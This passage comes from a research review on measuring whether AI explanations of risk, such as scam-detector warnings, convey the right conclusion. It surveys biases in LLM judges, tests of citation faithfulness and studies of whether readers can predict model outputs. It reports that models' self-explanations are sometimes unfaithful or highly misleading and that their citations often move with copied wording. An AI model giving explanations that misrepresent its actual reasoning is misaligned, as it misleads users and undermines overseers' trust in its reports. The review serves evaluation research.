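| Shared words | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| BERTScore (similarity of meaning) | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| General entailment model | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| MiniCheck (built to check support) | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.58 |

The general entailment model was the best scorer for short claims but was close to guessing on long answers, where even counting shared words worked much better. Long sources may partly explain this, because the same model did well on a different set of long answers that cited short quotations. The scorer with the best average on the other sets was often the wrong choice for a new set. Developers of explanations about scams or medicine would therefore need to test a scorer on examples of those explanations.

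The same paper also tested Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge. It scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on four sets of answers, always better than guessing, but returned no usable score for 15 per cent of items. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 labelled 160 items, they agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.83) but much less with people (about 0.47). They matched the human labels 93 and 88 per cent of the time on short claims, but only 58 and 63 per cent of the time on experts' questions. Each set had just 40 items, so the exact rates are uncertain, but agreement between two models is clearly not good evidence that they are right.

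### Did the model use the source it cited?

An entailment check cannot show whether the model used the source it cited. Wallat and colleagues devised the test described earlier, in which researchers copy a few words of an answer into another document and see whether the citation moves to that document. They reason that adding an irrelevant document should not change a faithful citation if the answer stays the same. They ran the test on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters, using questions people had typed into Google.

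The model cited the altered document for the copied words 57 per cent of the time when the document was relevant but previously uncited, 55 per cent when the model had already cited it for something else, and 12 per cent when it was a random document. These rates cover only the 63 to 70 per cent of cases in which the model repeated its original statement, so the 57 per cent would be 40 per cent or less as a share of all cases.

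Khan and Bhuyan, whose smaller model moved its citations less often, added a comparison that the original test lacked. They subtract the rate at which a model cites the document without the copied words:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{cited} \mid \text{words added}) - P(\text{cited} \mid \text{words not added})$$

This matters most for documents that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. The researchers chose these documents because the model had cited them, so the citation rate without the added words was 100 per cent. The model cited them somewhere in 79 to 90 per cent of cases after the words were added, which is therefore not strong evidence of unfaithful citing. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the copied statement, the effect of adding the words was between 10.6 and 19.7 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues also describe counting citations for the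 specific statement, so this problem may have affected their 55 per cent figure less.

Training a model to give correct answers does not seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan compared their model with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. None of the agents cited clearly more faithfully, and one moved its citations slightly more often. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points, but probably not a change of two or three.

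A citation that moves to another document shows that wording influences which document the model cites, but the model may still have used the original document when it wrote the answer. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that finding out would require examining the model's internal states.

### Authoritative and invented references

An LLM judge may score an answer higher because it has impressive references, which researchers call authority bias. According to *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026), a 2024 comparison by Chen and colleagues found that both people and LLM judges were susceptible to biases of this kind, and that judges accepted references as a sign of quality whether or not they were relevant. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tests for the bias by adding book citations, website references or quotations from famous people to an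 answer.

References don't always raise an answer's score, though. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) added real references from reputable sources to the end of answers, and GPT-4o mini did not raise the answers' scores. It often called the references unnecessary and gave that as a reason for a lower score. References may look like padding when listed at the end but seem to support an argument when placed within it. The experiment used only real, on-topic references, so it does not show whether GPT-4o mini would have noticed invented ones.

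Labels that suggest expertise have a clearer effect. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), models chose between two answers, each labelled with a source. They favoured answers labelled as an expert's most, followed by those labelled as a human's, a language model's and of unknown origin. In a test on creative writing, swapping the "human" and "language model" labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 per cent and Gemini's by 22 per cent.

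*When AI reviews science* (2026) added one sentence telling AI reviewers where a scientific paper came from. Attributing the paper to a "world-leading lab" raised its average score by 0.25 points, while attributing it to a "lesser-known institution" lowered it by 0.72. An AI judge with the same bias might mark down a sound warning because it cites a little-known charity rather than a famous hospital.

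In the newest large test of invented references, *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026), Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar gave seven models true and false claims with real citations, invented ones or none. Citations of either kind increased hallucination. The increase was largest, at 3 to 22 percentage points, when an invented citation accompanied a true claim. Claims about law were less affected than claims about general knowledge, and the prestige of the cited publication made almost no difference. Invented references can therefore make models less accurate, but the models were not acting as judges, so the test does not show how much such references would raise a judge's score.

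### Making judges check the conclusion

A judge that sees the cited source has a better basis for its verdict than the reference's reputation. This helps only partly, since the TREC judges had the source and still made many errors. In the investment example, a judge with all four cited sources could notice the missing qualifiers, but it would also need the uncited evidence to notice the regulator's warning.

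Asking about relevance and support separately can stop a judge from treating a source on the right subject as support. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) asked eight LLM judges whether each source was relevant and, separately, whether it supported the claim. One claim described a Taylor series, which is used in calculus to approximate functions, as a finite sum. It cited a textbook that defined the series as infinite, so the source was relevant but contradicted the claim. Because the researchers planted many errors of this kind, 79.3 per cent of the 624 citations were relevant but only 18.4 per cent supported their claims.

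On support, the judges' kappa ranged from 0.58 to 0.70, and cheap models did about as well as expensive ones. These figures may be too high, because six language models proposed the labels used as correct before a person reviewed them, and two of those models were also tested as judges. Some confusion remained despite the separate questions, and the six models disagreed about relevance most often when a source was on the right subject but contradicted the claim.

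Asking automated judges whether a claim is overstated can catch some dropped qualifiers. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) included this category, and three judges agreed with human annotators between 80.4 and 95.0 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied the category more strictly. For explanations of risk, judges would also need a category for understatement. An and colleagues had judges rate evidence and reasoning separately, and most risk-diluting explanations that cited the detector's cues scored low on reasoning.

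A judge can also check how facts relate to one another. Zheng and colleagues built a method that checks the order of events as well as each fact, and it scored more than 8 per cent higher than existing methods that check facts separately. The best of those scored only 56.6, so the new method probably still missed many of the misleading summaries.

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that adding more judges and taking a majority vote only averages their different standards, without showing which standard is right. It instead uses a set of correct labels to limit the error in the final score. Agnoli and colleagues similarly used 100 human judgements to correct their audit of Google's health answers.

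The most direct test of the conclusion is a blind verdict. A judge reads the explanation without seeing the case or the detector's score and decides how high the risk is. A program then compares this verdict with the detector's. For the investment offer, the judge would probably answer "low", and the mismatch would reveal the problem that precision and recall missed. None of these studies tested blind verdicts on explanations of risk. The closest measured result comes from the earlier work on sign accuracy, where a model that could not see the attribution table recorded 94 of 100 explanations perfectly. Blind verdicts may be less reliable, because judging an overall impression is harder than extracting a stated direction.

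A blind verdict can also match the detector's for bad reasons. An explanation that cited a harmless detail as proof of a scam would pass, and so would one that conveyed a false alarm. A second judge could reduce this problem by giving its own verdict based on all the evidence, without seeing the explanation. If the detector and this judge both consider the risk high but the explanation suggests that it is low, the explanation is probably at fault. If only the detector considers it high, the detector may be wrong. But LLM judges and people do not always react the same way to softened warnings, so a blind verdict from a model is only a prediction of what a human reader would conclude.

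## How can a study test whether readers draw the intended conclusion?

The most direct test is to have people read an explanation and then say what they conclude from it. Researchers often do this by asking people to predict what an AI system will do. In several of these tests, some explanations pleased readers or made them more confident without teaching them much. Most of the tests measured predictions about the system rather than judgements of risk, so a test of risk explanations needs a somewhat different design.

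### Predicting what the system will do

A system is simulatable if a person can predict its output. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a new case. In counterfactual simulation, they see a case, the system's output and an explanation, then predict the output for a changed version of the case. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes a variant in which people change a detail themselves to get a different output.

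For the bank message, a researcher might ask participants whether the detector would still flag it without the demand for an immediate update. With the invented numbers used earlier, removing the demand would lower the score from 0.75 to 0.40, so the right answer is no if the detector flags anything above 0.5. Participants who had read the warning explanation might guess this because it lists the demand as a reason for concern, while those who had read the risk-diluting explanation would have little reason to think the detector had flagged the message at all.

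Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a fair test of whether explanations help people predict a system's output. People can often predict the output by working out the right answer themselves, since a good system usually gives it. Hase and Bansal therefore chose cases so that the system was wrong half the time, and anyone who always gave the right answer would score 50 per cent. They also measured each person's accuracy before and after showing them explanations.

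In the study, 32 students predicted how models would classify film reviews and people's incomes, using five kinds of explanation. Only two of 20 comparisons showed a statistically significant gain in accuracy, and chance alone would typically produce one. Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. For film reviews, a rating of 5 out of 7 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The ratings were therefore a poor guide to what people had learned, although a modest relationship remains possible.

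An explanation can be factually correct and still give a false picture of the system. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca. It said yes, explaining that people in Morocco rarely eat pork for religious reasons. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 gave the opposite one. On a set of yes-or-no questions, models' answers matched what people inferred from the explanations about 80 per cent of the time.

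Chen and colleagues also had people rate how plausible the explanations were. These ratings had almost no correlation (about 0.01) with how often an explanation led to the right prediction. Noise in the ratings doesn't explain this, because different people's ratings correlated with one another at 0.39.

### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Explanations can raise confidence far more than accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to altered questions, first without explanations and then with them. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. With 700 predictions in each phase, chance could easily produce an accuracy gain of that size. Some people abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on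 the model's answer.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared useful explanations with empty ones. Their 189 participants practised choosing the best age at which to claim a US state pension, then took a test without help. A useful explanation might say that someone with a long life expectancy should claim later to get larger payments. An empty one might say only that claiming at 70 would pay the most. Both groups were equally satisfied with the AI, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. But their choices in the test were off by an average of 2.5 years after useful explanations and 3.1 years after empty ones.

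Two other ratings were more closely related to accuracy. People who said that the practice had prepared them well, or that the explanations had helped, tended to make smaller errors (correlations of −0.39 and −0.32). However, they gave these ratings after the test, which had shown them their error on each question, so they may just have been reporting how well they had done.

Ratings may also become uninformative when an explanation is faulty. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people graphs with highlighting meant to show which part a simulated AI had used to classify each one. The highlighting overlapped the correct part by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, depending on the group. Participants then predicted the AI's classifications, a task on which guessing would score 50 per cent.

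| Overlap with the correct part | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

People's ratings of the explanations correlated with how accurately they predicted the AI's output only in the group with fully correct highlighting. A developer who doesn't know whether the explanations are correct therefore cannot tell whether the ratings reflect that accuracy. Even in that group, only 14 of 51 people could describe the pattern that the AI used, so predicting an output and understanding the reason for it are partly separate skills.

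### Language models as substitute readers

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often have language models make the predictions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, report the share of the possible improvement that explanations achieve:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here *A* is the accuracy of the predictions with or without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 75 to 80 per cent, the gain is 0.05/0.25, or 20 per cent. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models' explanations of their own answers on subjects such as heart disease, and found gains of 11 to 37 per cent. But 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the answer wrong after reading them.

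Rewriting an explanation to make it more fluent can make it less useful. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth had one language model predict how others would answer questions about a passage. A plain template that quoted the sentence with the most influence on an earlier answer raised the share of predictions that exactly matched the answers by 10 to 17 percentage points. When another model rewrote the same evidence more fluently, the gain was only about 2 points. Systems like An and colleagues', which use a language model to turn a detector's cues into prose, could lose useful detail in the same way.

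Models are unreliable substitutes for people, though. In Hong and Roth's experiment with 28 people, which used questions with two possible answers, a language model matched a person's prediction only about 60 per cent of the time. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that models could often predict more than 70 per cent of a system's outputs without any explanation, in tests where always predicting the right answer would score 50 per cent. The models evidently made many of the same mistakes as the system. Results can also depend on which model does the predicting. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), training models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

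Someone who recognises phishing can predict a good detector's verdict without reading its explanation. A study of risk explanations therefore needs to include cases that the detector got wrong and record what each reader thought before reading the explanation.

### A design for explanations of risk

None of these experiments varied citation and interpretation separately while measuring readers' own risk estimates. A study could do so with four versions of each explanation, as here for the bank message:

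| | Cites the cues | Does not cite the cues |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | It says your account is suspended and demands an immediate update, as criminals' messages often do. | Its wording resembles messages that criminals often send. |
| Risk-diluting | It says your account is suspended and demands an immediate update, as banks' messages often do. | Its wording resembles messages that banks often send. |

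The detector has flagged every message in the study, but only half are scams. The rest are real false alarms, such as genuine security notices. Each message appears in all four versions, but no one sees the same message twice. Each person sees every version equally often. Without this rotation, an apparent effect of the explanation could come from differences between the messages, as may have happened in An and colleagues' study.

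The explanations leave out the detector's verdict, because readers who saw it would know the intended conclusion whatever else the explanation contained. A separate group sees only the verdict, as a baseline for judging whether the explanations add anything. The researchers could later repeat the study with the verdict visible, as it would be in most products, or replace the cues with links to external sources.

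For each message, participants answer these questions in order:

| What the question measures | Question |
|---|---|
| Risk estimate before the explanation | How likely is this to be a scam, from 0 to 100? How serious would the harm be if it were? |
| Risk estimate after the explanation | The same two questions |
| Action | Would you follow the link, delete the message, or ring the bank on a number you already have? |
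| Conclusion conveyed | Whatever you think yourself, how likely does the explanation suggest a scam is? |
| Groundedness: mention | Does the explanation refer to specific details of the message? |
| Groundedness: support | Do those details give good reason to accept its conclusion? |

A study can separate readers who misunderstood an explanation from those who rejected it by asking both what risk the explanation suggests and what they think the risk is. Suppose someone reads a risk-diluting explanation of a scam. If they say it suggests a 20 per cent chance but put the chance at 80 per cent themselves, they understood the reassurance and rejected it. If they answer 20 per cent to both questions, they may have accepted it, and their estimate from before reading it would show whether they changed their mind. If they answer 80 per cent to both, they missed the reassurance.

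The questions about groundedness come last because they could prompt people to examine the evidence more closely than usual. The initial risk question could also affect later answers, since people may stick to their first answer. To measure this effect, a randomly chosen group of participants could skip the initial question.

### What different results would mean

Suppose readers put the chance of a scam at 50 on average before seeing an explanation. The table shows three possible results, using invented averages for readers' estimates after they see the explanation.

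| Result | Warning, cues | Warning, no cues | Diluting, cues | Diluting, no cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only interpretation matters | 65 | 65 | 40 | 40 |
| Cited cues alarm readers | 70 | 65 | 45 | 40 |
| Cited cues lend authority | 70 | 65 | 35 | 40 |

If readers' judgements depend only on how the explanation interprets the cues, citing the cues makes no difference. If the cues alarm readers, citing them raises the risk estimate even when the explanation calls them harmless, so citation would partly protect against dilution. If citing the cues makes the explanation seem more authoritative, both warnings and reassurances become more convincing. An and colleagues' idea of a grounding illusion implies this third outcome, which is the dangerous one.

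Citing cues adds 5 points to the warning and subtracts 5 from the reassurance, so averaging over the two interpretations would hide the effect of authority. Researchers would have to compare the effect of citing cues in the two kinds of explanation. Perceived groundedness cannot show which of the three cases applies either, because readers might rate an explanation as fully grounded for mentioning details in all of them.

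### How many people the study needs

Suppose that risk estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points and that researchers want to detect a difference of 5. For two separate groups, the number of people in each is

$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 25^2}{5^2} = 392$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. If each person judged only one message, each of the eight versions (four for scams and four for false alarms) would need 392 people, or 3,136 in total. The study would need fewer people if each judged several messages. For example, if people's estimates for two messages correlate at 0.3, a single comparison would need about 274 people who each see one message with cues and one without.

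Some questions need more people than others:

- **Authority:** If cited cues raise estimates by 5 points in warnings and lower them by 5 in risk-diluting explanations, 196 people per version are enough to detect the 10-point contrast. If the cues affect only one kind of explanation, the contrast is 5 points and takes 784 people per version.
- **No effect of citation:** To conclude that only interpretation matters, researchers must rule out an effect of 5 points in either direction. With the equivalence test described earlier, this takes about 428 people per group if the true effect is zero.
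- **Action:** Detecting a rise from 50 to 55 per cent in the share of people who choose a safe action takes about 1,560 people per group.

More participants cannot make up for too few messages. Suppose the effect of citing cues averages 5 points but varies between messages with a standard deviation of 8. With 18 messages, the number in An and colleagues' study, researchers who wanted to generalise to other messages would have only about a 70 per cent chance of detecting the effect, however many people took part.

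The required sample also grows with the square of the assumed standard deviation. Baer and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of 17.3 points for accuracy, but it was 23.7 among people who saw fully correct highlighting and 17.9 among those who saw 85 per cent overlap. Comparing those two groups with the planned power would have taken about 50 per cent more people, and the result was inconclusive. A small pilot study would help to avoid such an underestimate.

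### When the system is wrong

When a detector raises a false alarm, a reader who draws the intended conclusion has been misled. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to judge the reader's conclusion against the system's verdict, the true outcome, or what an expert would conclude from the evidence.

Suppose the detector gives a genuine bank notice a 75 per cent chance of being a scam, and an expert who reads the notice estimates 40 per cent. One reader answers 70 after seeing the warning explanation, and a similar reader answers 20 after seeing the risk-diluting one. The warning worked better if the standard is the detector's verdict, but the risk-diluting explanation worked better if the standard is the true outcome, and slightly better if it is the expert's estimate. For a real scam, the warning would probably work better by the last two standards.

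| Standard | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| System's verdict | Auditing a system or contesting its decision | Treats being misled by a false alarm as success |
| True outcome | Scams and other cases where researchers can establish the truth | A single outcome reveals little about a probability |
| Expert's conclusion | Individual medical or credit risks, where outcomes are late or uncertain | Experts disagree and can share the same mistakes |

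To test whether an explanation communicates the system's verdict, a study should compare readers' conclusions with that verdict. Someone refused a loan needs to know why the lender's model rated them a high risk, even if the model was wrong, so that they can challenge it. But this comparison alone cannot show that an explanation helps people judge risk. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) noted that few studies test whether explanations help people predict the true answer instead of the model's output. Shymanski and colleagues' experiment is an exception because it scored people against the best age to claim.

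The true outcome matters most to someone who might lose money, but researchers have to judge estimates over many cases. They can average the squared difference between each estimate and the outcome, counting a scam as 1 and a harmless message as 0. If three in ten flagged messages are scams, a reader who always says 30 per cent has an average squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.57 for one who always says 90 per cent. Someone who could tell the scams from the false alarms would have a lower error than either.

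Outcomes can also be missing or misleading. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have defaulted. A patient who heeds a warning about two medicines may stay well because of it, which makes the warning look mistaken. In such cases, experts' conclusions are the better standard, provided the experts see all the evidence but not the AI's verdict. Using several experts would also show how much they disagree, which matters for decisions such as the sepsis doses described earlier.

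A study of scam warnings should compare readers' risk estimates mainly with whether each flagged case was actually a scam, and use the detector's verdict to check whether readers understood the explanation. A good explanation would raise risk estimates more for scams than for false alarms. One that raised both equally would convey the detector's verdict well but leave readers no better at spotting its mistakes.

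### From study participants to people facing real losses

Most of these experiments used students, volunteers or paid online participants, and none compared them with people facing real losses. Findings about what readers understand should apply outside the study better than findings about what they do. Understanding what an explanation implies depends mainly on reading skill and knowledge of the subject, so an explanation that confuses participants will probably confuse other people too. How people act on a risk also depends on fear, time pressure and how much they could lose, which a questionnaire hardly reproduces.

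A study's participants matter as well as its stakes. Baer and colleagues recruited only people with at least a bachelor's degree, yet many could not use fully correct explanations. An and colleagues suggest that misleading reassurance may do more harm to older adults and people who know little about online security, and their university-based recruitment may have missed these groups. Shymanski and colleagues cite evidence that experts' ratings are more informative than lay people's.

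Paying people for good decisions helps only a little. In Shymanski and colleagues' test, participants lost a quarter of the maximum bonus on a question for each year of error, yet they were as satisfied with empty explanations as with useful ones. Missing a bonus is also much less serious than losing one's savings. Studies in which half the messages are scams may also make people more suspicious than they would be of an ordinary inbox.

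Because it would be unethical to play down a real scam to see who loses money, researchers could send simulated scams to people who have agreed to take part in a security study. The scams would arrive unannounced among participants' ordinary messages, and researchers would explain each one soon afterwards. Including older adults and people who have already lost money to fraud would show whether the results from students hold for them. For loans and medicine, the closest safe equivalent is to have real applicants, patients or doctors judge past cases whose outcomes are known.
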